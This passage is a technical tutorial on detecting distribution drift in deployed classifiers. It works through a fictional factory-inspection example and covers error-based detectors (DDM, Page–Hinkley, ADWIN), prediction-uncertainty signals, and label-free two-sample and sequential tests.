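# When a deployed model should update: drift detection, class prototype change and the risk of forgetting

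## What a model faces after deployment, and what an update is

A machine-learning classifier is trained on a fixed collection of examples and then applied to new ones, on the assumption that both come from the same probability distribution. That assumption tends to fail eventually, because sensors age, suppliers change and people alter their habits. Researchers call such a change over time *drift*, or distribution shift, and the usual remedy is to update the model. But an update requires labels, computing time and staff attention, and it can erase knowledge that is still useful. So someone has to decide, or set a rule for deciding, when an update is worth making.

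A camera above a conveyor belt photographs every metal housing that passes, and an image classifier sorts the housings into good, scratched and dented. The factory and its numbers are fictional. The photographs form a *data stream*, a sequence of examples that arrive over time, singly or in small batches, with no fixed end. The photograph at time $t$ is $x_t$, and its true label is $y_t$. The classifier has to answer before anyone knows $y_t$. An inspector checks only a few housings an hour, so most true labels never arrive.

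### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ describes how often each combination of photograph and label turns up. It factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y),$$

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

*Covariate shift* changes the inputs, $P(x)$, and leaves $P(y\mid x)$ alone. The lamp over the belt yellows with age and every photograph comes out darker, but the same marks still count as scratches. *Label shift* changes the class proportions, $P(y)$, while each class looks the same. A worn tool might raise the share of scratched housings from 2% to 20%, while the scratches look much like last year's. *Concept shift* changes $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and label. A customer tightens the specification, and hairline marks that used to pass now count as scratches.

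Label shift can change the right verdict on an image even when the appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose, ignoring dents, that a faint line appears in photographs of 60% of scratched housings and, as a harmless reflection, in 5% of good ones. When 2% of housings are scratched, Bayes' theorem gives a housing with a faint line about a 20% chance of being scratched. When 20% are scratched, the chance is 75%, so the right verdict changes from good to scratched.

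Much of the literature uses a coarser pair of terms, *real drift* for a change in $P(y\mid x)$ and *virtual drift* for a change in $P(x)$ alone. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) found several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift" in use, and the confusion persists. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) calls a drift virtual if every input from the old data keeps its old label. The model may still need updating after such a drift, because its accuracy can fall even though the old labels remain correct. For example, black housings, once rare, might come to make up half the items on the belt, and the classifier's rough boundary between good and scratched ones, learned from a handful of photographs, might turn out to be wrong. Accuracy can also fall when a housing of an entirely new design arrives.

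As Gama and colleagues point out, it matters whether any of these changes affects the predictions and whether it shows up in $P(x)$, where a monitor can find it without labels. A change can do one without the other. The yellowing lamp shifts the average pixel brightness but may do no harm. The tightened specification doesn't alter the photographs, so no statistic computed from unlabelled photographs can reveal it.

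### Four patterns in time

Drift is *abrupt* when one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as when a technician swaps the camera for one with a different calibration. It is *incremental* when the data pass through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. *Gradual* drift means more than slow change. The old and new sources alternate for a while, and the new one becomes more frequent, as when a supplier's new alloy turns up in a few crates, then in most, then in all of them. Some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026) note in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. *Recurring* drift brings back an earlier state, such as the low winter sun that comes through the factory window each December. A glove that falls on the belt and appears in one photograph is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

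How far the data have moved and how fast they are moving are separate quantities. For some distance $D$ between distributions, Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, give the magnitude of a drift between times $t$ and $u$ as $D(P_t,P_u)$, and its rate as

$$\frac{D(P_{t+\Delta t},\,P_t)}{\Delta t}.$$

The paper also defines path length, the sum of the small distances covered along the way. Both measures are needed because drift caused by the winter sun, for example, has a magnitude of roughly zero from one June to the next but a large path length.

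### Embeddings, prototypes and pseudo-labels

Comparing raw photographs is awkward, since two pictures of the same scratch can differ in almost every pixel. A neural classifier first passes each image through an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers, its feature vector or *embedding*. Training pushes images of the same class towards nearby embeddings. The *prototype* of a class, also known as its centroid or class mean, is the average embedding of its examples. If $f$ is the encoder and $n_c$ the number of examples with label $c$, the prototype is

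$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i).$$

Three scratched housings with the two-dimensional embeddings (2, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 5) have the prototype (3, 3). Real embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Some classifiers give a new image the label of the nearest prototype.

Prototypes give each class its own version of magnitude and rate. *Prototype displacement* is the distance between a class's current prototype and a fixed reference prototype, such as the one from the week of installation. *Prototype change rate* is how far the prototype moves per unit of time, from one window of data to the next.

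The formula uses the true label $y_i$, which is mostly missing on the factory line. The common substitute is a *pseudo-label*, which is the model's own prediction. This works while the model is mostly right. If dim light leads the classifier to label good housings as scratched, their embeddings enter the average for the scratched class and move it towards the good class, and the next round of pseudo-labels may be worse.

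### What counts as an update

"Update" covers any change to the deployed model, and the options differ a great deal in reach.

| Update | What changes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Move a prototype | The stored average for one class; the encoder stays fixed | Boundaries with neighbouring classes, especially if pseudo-labels are wrong |
| Supply a new context (labelled examples that some models take as input along with the new case) | The examples; the parameters stay fixed | Cases that only the discarded examples covered |
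| Take a few gradient steps (small parameter corrections that reduce error on recent data) | Some or all parameters, possibly the encoder's | Accuracy on whatever the recent data lack; old prototypes, if the encoder moves |
| Retrain in full | A new model, fitted on a stored set of data, replaces the old one | Anything missing from the stored data; consistency with earlier verdicts |

The most discussed harm from an update is *forgetting*, a loss of accuracy on data the model handled before. Let $a_{i,i}$ be accuracy on test set $i$ just after the model learned that material, and $a_{i,j}$ the accuracy on the same test set after later training on material $j$. The difference $a_{i,j}-a_{i,i}$ is called *backward transfer*, and a negative value means forgetting. If the classifier scored 96% on silver housings and scores 81% after an update on black ones, backward transfer is −0.15. The standard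 countermeasure is *replay*, which stores some older examples and mixes them into each update.

Updates can also do other kinds of harm. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) collects evidence that adding training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. People who work with a classifier also learn when to trust it. An update can invalidate what they learned, and the joint performance of people and model then drops until they relearn it. Hatherley's scenarios come from medicine, but the same problems apply to industrial inspection. If an inspector has learned that the classifier reports too many scratches near the rim, an update can make that knowledge wrong. If two production lines update their models separately on local data, they may start to classify identical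 housings differently.

### Passive and active updating

*Passive* learning updates the model on every batch, whether or not anything has changed, while *active* learning updates it only when a detector finds a change. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "active learning" means choosing which examples to label.) Gama and colleagues call these approaches "blind" and "informed", which are perhaps better names. Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every Sunday night, is also passive. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) groups periodic retraining with online updates because neither requires evidence of a shift.

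Khan and Sadaoui give a generic active loop. The system adds each new example to a window of recent data, drops the oldest example when the window is full, predicts a label, and computes a drift metric such as the error rate. If the metric exceeds a threshold, the system retrains on the window with true labels and then empties it. When detection is quick, however, the window still holds mostly old data. With a window of 1,000 examples and an alarm 100 examples after an abrupt change, 90% of the retraining set predates the change. Some detectors use an earlier warning threshold so the system can start collecting fresh examples before the alarm.

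Passive methods don't need to detect drift, but Gama and colleagues observe that they discard old knowledge at a constant speed, which is too slow just after an abrupt change and pointless when nothing is changing. They suit gradual and incremental drift, where no single moment stands out for a detector. They also tend to need many labels. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports that the vast majority of passive methods still rely on labelled data, which the factory mostly doesn't have.

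Alippi, Qi and Roveri (2017) argue in *Learning in nonstationary environments* that the choice between adapting continuously and retraining when a detector fires depends on how fast the process changes and how much computation the operator can tolerate. They propose a hybrid that combines both. Continuous monitoring does not require continuous updating. Hatherley uses the term "dynamic updating" for constant monitoring with separate, occasional updates.

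### Why two fields want opposite things

Stream mining (or streaming machine learning) has prioritized fast adaptation and continual learning has prioritized retention, but the two fields study formally the same problem. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 70 works on learning in very small devices, defines both settings by a change in the distribution at some time after deployment. They differ in whether past knowledge is still supposed to matter. A pressure-sensor calibration model has no use for last month's calibration, whereas a brain–machine interface that learns a new motor command must keep the old ones.

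Different evaluation methods reinforce the divide between stream mining and continual learning. Stream miners typically work with data generated in real time, under tight memory limits and with one pass over each example. They use *prequential* evaluation, in which the model predicts each example, receives a score, and only then trains on it. Remembering an old concept therefore improves the score only if that concept returns. Continual learning grew out of the discovery that neural networks lose old skills when they train on new ones. Its classic benchmarks split a stored dataset into parts, such as handwritten zeros and ones followed by twos and threes, and test the model on every digit so far. A network that simply keeps training ends up with almost no accuracy on the earlier digits. *MIST* (2026) notes that a single pass over the data makes this worse.

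The factory needs both. A tightened specification should overwrite the old rule, and an order for black housings should leave the silver ones alone.

Cossu and colleagues tested methods from both fields on streams built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the first stream, the task was always odd versus even, and new digits arrived two at a time. In the second, all the digits were present throughout, but the task changed from odd versus even to greater than four, and so on through five tasks. They scored the methods by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged over test sets for the current and all earlier concepts.

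On the first stream, plain continuous training of a small neural network averaged 0.46. An adaptive random forest, a stream-mining ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.40. The same network with replay from a memory of 500 images scored 0.94 but did slightly worse on the newest digits. On the second stream, replay averaged 0.27 and the other methods 0.24. Replay also made the current task harder to learn, because the stored examples had labels that contradicted it.

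One yes-or-no output cannot answer both "odd?" and "greater than four?", so part of the heavy loss on old tasks in those last averages is the expected result of successful adaptation. Replay's trouble with the *current* task is more informative. The test conditions were also easier than those in a factory, because every method worked on fixed features that the experimenters had computed in advance from the whole dataset, and the continual-learning methods received the exact time of each change.

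Recent papers try to join the fields. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing a fast learner that tracks the current concept with a slow deep network that consolidates knowledge and shares its features with the fast one. The paper sketches this design but reports no experiments. Cabrera Martin and colleagues classify more than 100 studies in a single taxonomy of drift, forgetting and class imbalance. They conclude that adaptive ensembles and meta-learning (methods that learn how to adapt) consistently beat static models under combined drift, but they also report a lack of standard benchmarks across domains, which makes it hard to judge how consistent the advantage is. So far the merger consists mainly of a shared vocabulary and a sensible recommendation to measure adaptation and retention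 together. Cossu and colleagues acknowledge that a unified approach is still missing.

### From signal to update

In an active system, four steps lead from changed data to a changed model. The *signal* is a number computed from the stream, such as the error rate on inspected housings or the displacement of the scratched prototype. The *test* checks whether the signal has moved further than chance would explain. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes two main families of test: statistical tests on the data, and thresholds on prediction error. Many statistical tests compare recent data with a *reference window*, a stored sample of normal data. The *decision* is whether the expected gain in accuracy justifies the resources an update requires and the risk of forgetting. The last step is the *update*.

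The test can raise a *false alarm*, which is a detection when the distribution has not changed, or it can detect a real change late. The *detection delay* is the number of examples between a change and its detection. Gama and colleagues suggest reporting false alarms as an average run length (the expected time between them) and counting them only on data without drift, because a gradual drift can justify several alarms. At 20 housings a minute, a delay of 600 examples means half an hour of bad sorting, and an average run length of 9,600 examples means one false alarm per eight-hour shift. Lowering the threshold generally shortens both the delay and the time between false alarms. If every alarm triggers an update, the factory will then make needless updates more often, and each one risks forgetting.

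Even when a drift alarm is correct, the model may not need an update. If a lamp yellows and the photographs taken under it get darker, the inputs have drifted, but an update gains nothing if the classifier sorts the dark photographs as accurately as the bright ones.

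## Detecting drift from a model's errors

A classifier's error rate is the most direct signal of whether it needs an update. It can reveal even a tightened specification, which a monitor of the photographs would miss. But measuring it requires true labels, which someone has to supply. For each labelled example, let $e_t$ be 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. An error-based detector has to distinguish a lasting rise in the error rate from a chance cluster of errors in this sequence.

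### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After $i$ labelled examples, $p_i$ is the share of errors so far, and

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

is its standard deviation if the errors are independent. DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest, and checks each new value against two levels:

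$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min},\qquad \text{drift: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}.$$

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts storing examples. If the error rate then falls back below that level, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the model. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the system trains a new model on only the stored examples and restarts its error count.

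Suppose the housing classifier has misclassified 10% of 1,000 labelled examples. Then $s_{\min}$ is about 0.0095 and the drift level is about 12.85%. If the error rate jumps to 20%, $p_i+s_i$ reaches the warning level after about 105 more examples and the drift level after about 240. That leaves roughly 135 examples for training the new model. After 10,000 examples at a 10% error rate, the drift level is only 10.9%, but the same jump takes about 640 examples to detect.

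Detection slows down because $p_i$ averages over the whole history. Let $n$ be the number of quiet examples, $\Delta$ the jump in the error rate and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 here. After $d$ new examples the running average has risen by $\Delta d/(n+d)$. It has to rise by about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, since $s_i$ on the left-hand side supplies most of the third standard deviation. Solving for $d$ gives

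$$d\approx\frac{2\sigma\sqrt n}{\Delta-2\sigma/\sqrt n}.$$

As the history grows to $n$ examples, the margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the effect of each new error shrinks faster, as $1/n$. The delay therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, and after 100,000 examples without drift it exceeds 1,900 examples.

Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. But DDM repeats the test after every example, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the stream.

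The tests of the drift detection method (DDM) used eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples per concept. On one of them, where the rule for labelling coloured shapes changes twice, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, gained much less and did slightly worse with DDM on three of the eight datasets. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree with DDM had 10.4% errors on the last day of data, against 12.5% for a tree trained on the previous year. That day contains only 48 examples, so the difference is a single prediction. The last week, with 336 examples, gives stronger evidence, with 19.9% errors against 24.7%.

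DDM's successor EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors instead of the error rate. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), this makes it much more sensitive to gradual change.

### Cumulative sums and the Page–Hinkley test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is much older than streaming machine learning. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, in a paper on continuous inspection. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, give a one-sided version as

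$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-k),$$

where $p_0$ is the normal error rate and $k$ is a small slack term. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. With $p_0=0.10$ and $k=0.005$, every error adds 0.895 to the sum and every correct prediction subtracts 0.105. In normal operation the sum hovers near zero. After a jump of $\Delta$ it climbs by $\Delta-k$ per example on average, so the expected delay is about $\lambda/(\Delta-k)$.

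The stream-learning library CapyMOA sets $k$ to 0.005 and $\lambda$ to 50 by default for its Page–Hinkley detector. With these values, the formula gives a delay of about 526 examples for detecting a jump in the error rate from 10% to 20%. Halving $\lambda$ halves the delay but makes false alarms much more frequent. A continuous random-walk approximation of the sum gives an average run between false alarms of about 22,000 examples, down from about 450,000.

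The closely related Page–Hinkley test replaces the fixed $p_0$ with the running mean of the errors, so the user doesn't have to specify the normal error rate in advance. The scikit-multiflow implementation, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley*, has no equivalent of DDM's warning level.

### ADWIN

With ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine how much history to keep. The detector holds a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with $n_0$ examples and a newer part with $n_1$. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, ADWIN reports a change and drops the oldest data. The basic cut condition is

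$$|\hat\mu_0-\hat\mu_1|\ge\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad m=\frac{n_0n_1}{n_0+n_1},\quad n=n_0+n_1.$$

ADWIN's test rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent values is likely to stray from its expectation. This limit is looser for an average of fewer values, so ADWIN requires a bigger difference between the averages of the two parts of its window when either part is short.

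The confidence parameter $\delta$ controls false alarms. If the true error rate is constant throughout the window, the probability of a cut at any one step is at most $\delta$. This bound applies to each step separately, so the probability of at least one false alarm over a long stream can exceed $\delta$. Changing $\delta$ has only a small effect on the required difference, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With a window of about 5,000 examples, dividing $\delta$ by ten raises the required difference by only about 7%.

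Here are the expected delays for the jump from 10% to 20%, ignoring random fluctuations.

| Detector | After 1,000 quiet examples | After 10,000 quiet examples |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| Page–Hinkley ($k=0.005$, $\lambda=50$) | 710 | 540 |
| ADWIN ($\delta=0.002$, basic condition) | 4,200 | 920 |

The rows show that a long period without drift before the change makes DDM slower to detect it and the other two methods faster. The long period gives ADWIN a more precise estimate of the old error rate, and it keeps Page–Hinkley's running mean from rising so quickly after the change. The delays are not a fair comparison between the methods, because the three settings produce false alarms at different rates. Common implementations of ADWIN also use a tighter condition that accounts for the variance in the window, which shortens both of its delays.

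ADWIN can still miss slow drift. If the error rate climbs in a straight line across the whole window, the average error rates on either side of any split differ by exactly half the total rise. Suppose an earlier alarm has just emptied the window, and the error rate then climbs from 10% to 20% over 10,000 examples. The averages differ by 5 percentage points, but with $\delta=0.002$ even the most favourable split requires a difference of 5.8 points, so ADWIN raises no alarm during the climb. It would detect the change later if the error rate settled at 20% and the window could keep growing.

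Capping ADWIN's window removes that second chance. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, used ADWIN with a window of 500 examples to trigger retraining and found that it missed gradual drift. Under the basic condition, the error rates in two halves of such a window must differ by about 23 percentage points for ADWIN to detect drift. The drift in that experiment took 1,000 examples, so if the error rate rose evenly, the halves' average error rates would differ by only a quarter of the total rise. Dasari also found that tightening $\delta$ from 0.002 to 0.001 sometimes made ADWIN miss abrupt drift. That change barely raises the threshold, so detection was probably already marginal. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection* calls ADWIN the gold standard for error-based triggers because it handles abrupt and gradual drift without manual tuning, but that looks too generous when the window is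 capped.

### Prediction uncertainty

An error stream throws away a lot of information. A correct prediction made with 51% confidence and one made with 99% confidence both count as zero. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose a finer signal, published at the AAAI conference in 2025. Their Prediction Uncertainty Index, or PU-index, is

$$u_i=1-f_{y_i}(x_i),$$

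where $f_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. If a dim lamp lowers that probability for a scratched housing from 0.95 to 0.60, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The verdict is still correct, so the error rate stays the same.

Lu and colleagues prove that a change in the error rate always changes the histogram of the index, provided that no bin ever contains both correct and wrong predictions. They also show, with a two-class counterexample, that the histogram can change while the error rate stays the same. In one window, half the examples have an index above 0.9 and half have an index of at most 0.1. In another, half lie between 0.8 and 0.9 and half between 0.1 and 0.2. Both windows have 50% errors, but their histograms differ.

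Neither proof establishes how soon a test will detect the change in a finite sample. The first result is nearly true by construction, because the bins determine the error rate. If only the error rate changes, a test over many bins can have less power than a test of the error rate alone. The proofs therefore don't support Lu and colleagues' description of the index as "theoretically proven always to outperform" error-based measures.

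PUDD, the detector from Lu and colleagues, puts all wrong predictions in one bin and sorts the correct ones into several bins by their index. It tries every cut between chunks of data (usually 1,000 examples each), compares the histograms on either side with a chi-square test, and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value falls below a threshold. It does not correct for the number of cuts, so the threshold is not the false-alarm rate for the whole stream.

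PUDD was compared with seven older detectors, including DDM, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, on eight datasets with three classifiers. When the classifiers trained on every chunk, PUDD had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and classifier. When they trained only at the start and after alarms, it had the highest accuracy in 15. But those counts use the best of three PUDD thresholds for each combination. No single threshold came first in more than 8 of the 24.

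PUDD's accuracy gains are mostly small. With a neural network that trained on every chunk, its best accuracy on the electricity data was 74.9%, against 72.3% for the best older detector. On flight delays, the figures were 63.4% and 63.0%. PUDD also did clearly worse in some cases. With a naive Bayes classifier that trained only after alarms, it reached at most 62.8% on the electricity data, while Page–Hinkley reached 70.0%.

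All of these figures measure accuracy after adaptation, which is only indirect evidence of detection. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that better accuracy does not show that a detector found real drift. Up to a point, detectors that fire more often tend to score better because they retrain the classifier on recent data more often. PUDD's strictest threshold had the most first places, which is some evidence against that explanation here. Detection delays and false-alarm counts would test detection better than accuracy does.

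### Late labels and rare classes

The PU-index, like the error rate, requires true labels. DDM assumes that feedback follows each prediction, although Gama and colleagues acknowledge that some applications provide only part of it. If the inspector on the factory line labels four housings an hour, collecting the 240 labelled examples in the DDM calculation takes 60 hours. At 20 housings a minute, the classifier sorts 72,000 housings in that time, or 192,000 with the longer quiet history. If the labels also arrive a week late, the alarm is delayed by another week.

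If the inspector mostly checks housings that look doubtful, the measured error rate describes those housings, and a new fault among the rest can go undetected. Pseudo-labels can't replace the inspector's labels because they are the model's own predictions, so the measured error would be zero. Tests that need no labels have to use the inputs or the model's outputs.

An overall error rate can be almost useless for detecting drift in a rare class. Suppose 2% of housings are scratched and the classifier, which used to catch 90% of them, now catches 40%. This is a serious failure for a factory that wants to find scratches, but the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11%. If the change came after 1,000 stable examples, DDM would on average never reach its drift level of 12.85%. If it came after 10,000, DDM would need about 29,000 more labelled examples to detect it. Tracking errors on scratched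 housings separately makes the fall obvious, but this method can use only one label in fifty.

A detector can also raise too many false alarms. Dasari tried to calibrate ADWIN on 590,000 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 configurations, the detector used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the designated start of the drift. Dasari blames the class imbalance for making the error stream volatile. Imbalance can't be the full explanation, because ADWIN's guarantee holds for independent errors whatever the error rate. More likely, the errors came in bursts or the error rate changed before the designated start. If the rate did change early, some of the alarms counted as false were correct.

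### When the model keeps learning

Even with immediate labels, an error monitor can fail if the classifier continually updates itself. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of ten decision trees that learn from every example. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector and is replaced when that detector signals drift. A separate CUSUM monitor, of the kind an operator might want, tracked the forest's errors.

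The monitor detects a rise in the error rate only if it lasts long enough. With a threshold of $\lambda=50$ and a slack of 0.01, a jump of 33 percentage points has to persist for about 156 examples before the sum reaches the threshold. If the forest recovers sooner, the sum falls back towards zero. In 100 experimental runs, this monitor detected none of the jumps larger than 24 points. At $\lambda=25$, it missed every jump below 11 points because the signal was weak. It missed only 8% of jumps near 33 points but 96% of jumps of 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to larger changes. A threshold of 8 detected most jumps above 15 points but caused far too many false alarms once the data contained some noise.

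To find what erased the signal, Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the forest's adaptation switched off. Ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, and the first tree replacement removed only 0.71%. Yet for a 33-point jump at $\lambda=50$, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes with all replacements blocked, 18 with only the first one allowed, and none with the normal forest. A small reduction in error is enough to prevent the alarm when the sum is just below the threshold.

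These streams are synthetic and provide a label after every prediction, but the same arithmetic should apply to any monitor that accumulates evidence from a model that recovers quickly. Windowed detectors are less affected. An external ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 30 points when it ran its test on every example, as the forest's internal detectors did. With the software's default settings, it ran the test only once every 32 examples and missed more than half of the jumps above 35 points.

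A missed alarm matters even if accuracy has already recovered. The operator never finds out that the process changed, and accuracy on current data does not show what the constant learning has overwritten. One remedy is to run a frozen copy of the classifier alongside the one that learns and monitor the copy's errors, which persist for as long as the change does.

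## Detecting drift without labels

The camera on the factory line takes 1,200 photographs in the time the inspector takes to label four housings. A detector that needs no labels can compare all 1,200 photographs with the reference window, so it can react within minutes.

### Two-sample tests

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. The simplest case has one number per photograph, such as its brightness. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two windows,

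$$D=\sup_z\,|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{rec}}(z)|,$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a window's values that are at most $z$. If four reference photographs have brightness 50, 52, 54 and 56, and four recent ones have 45, 47, 49 and 53, then three quarters of the recent values and none of the reference values are at most 49. The statistic is 0.75.

An image or an embedding has many features. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, test each of the $K$ features separately and apply the *Bonferroni correction*, raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$ instead of $\alpha$. Separate tests can't detect a change in how features vary together if each feature keeps its own distribution, such as when two features that used to rise together now move in opposite directions.

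*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares all features jointly. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages that any function from a certain class of smooth functions can produce. In practice it comes down to comparing pairs of examples. A kernel such as $k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma}$ gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and the estimate is

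$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2=\bar k_{\text{rec,rec}}+\bar k_{\text{ref,ref}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{rec,ref}},$$

where each $\bar k$ is an average over pairs of different examples. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the recent window, 0.58 within the reference window and 0.55 between them, the squared MMD is 0.08. The value of $\sigma$ sets the scale at which differences count. Rabanser and colleagues use the median distance in the pooled sample. The number of pairs grows with the square of the window size, so they ran MMD on at most 1,000 recent examples.

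### From a distance to a p-value

Interpreting 0.75 or 0.08 requires knowing how large the statistic gets by chance. A *permutation test* measures this by shuffling the examples between the two windows and recomputing the statistic. If both windows come from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the pooled examples was equally likely. The eight values in the brightness example can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. In 16 of them the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.75 or more, so the p-value is 16/70, or about 0.23. With only eight photographs, a gap of 0.75 is not enough evidence of drift.

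Bigger windows have too many divisions to list, so the test samples them:

1. Compute the statistic, for example MMD, on the real windows.
2. Pool the examples, shuffle them, and split them into two windows of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again on the shuffled windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $w$ times, and count the $b$ shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
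5. Report $p=(b+1)/(w+1)$.

If 11 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real statistic, $p = (11 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.012$. The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula for distinct random permutations under certain conditions. Much published software leaves out the added 1s. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this understates p-values by about $1/w$ for $w$ shuffles and can produce an impossible value of zero. The formula also limits how small a p-value can get, so a Bonferroni correction over 512 embedding features, which requires $p$ below 0.0001, needs at least about 10,000 shuffles.

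Shuffling assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. Consecutive housings often come from the same crate, so ordinary variation between crates can make a recent window look different from the reference even when the process is stable. Taking one photograph at random from each crate reduces this problem but makes the test slower.

### Raw inputs or embeddings

Rabanser and colleagues ran these tests on raw pixels and on several compressed representations, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes, at several strengths. With 100 recent images, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected 36% of the shifts on raw pixels and 47% on the classifier's output probabilities. With 1,000 images, they detected 54% and 70%. MMD did best on the features of an untrained autoencoder (a network that compresses its input). With 100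 images, it detected 43% of shifts on those features and 28% on raw pixels. Joint testing with MMD had no clear advantage over many separate tests.

A compressed representation can also hide a shift, because many different inputs map to the same features. Rabanser and colleagues consider this unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, reduce the risk by testing both the raw data and a learned representation. If the encoder keeps learning, its embeddings can also move while the photographs stay the same.

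### Why repeated tests keep raising false alarms

A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the factory tests every 200 photographs, it runs 48 tests per eight-hour shift and should expect 2.4 false alarms. The chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{48}$, or 91%, if the tests are independent. In practice they are not, because they share a reference window. If that window is slightly unrepresentative, false alarms come in runs.

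Correcting for the number of tests is hard when monitoring has no planned end. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adds that a naive correction is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between tests.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 days of daily tests on income data that had not drifted. The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in industry. It sorts a feature into bins and computes $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of examples in bin $i$ in the two windows being compared. With 50 examples a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it raised one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it raised almost none. The usual threshold of 0.2 does not depend on sample size. With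 ten bins and 50 examples, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18, for each feature, and the data had 14 features that could each exceed the threshold.

Singh's other results are harder to interpret. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests raised alarms on an average of at most 0.4 of 30 days, although a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5. The tests were evidently stricter than 5%, which may partly explain why MMD missed nearly all the drift that Singh later injected. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it.

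### Betting against exchangeability

*Sequential tests* stay valid however often someone checks them. They are usually built as a bet that the data are not *exchangeable*. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely, as with independent draws from a fixed distribution. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets at odds that are fair if the data are exchangeable. While they are, the capital is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The gambler then can't profit on average, so a very large capital is evidence of drift.

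Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, use a particularly simple bet. They pair each new image with a stored one, and a small neural network guesses which is newer. If the images are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, however good it is. After $n$ pairs and $S_n$ correct guesses, the capital is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^{n}}.$$

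Each correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average exactly 1. Thirteen correct guesses in a row take the capital past 100.

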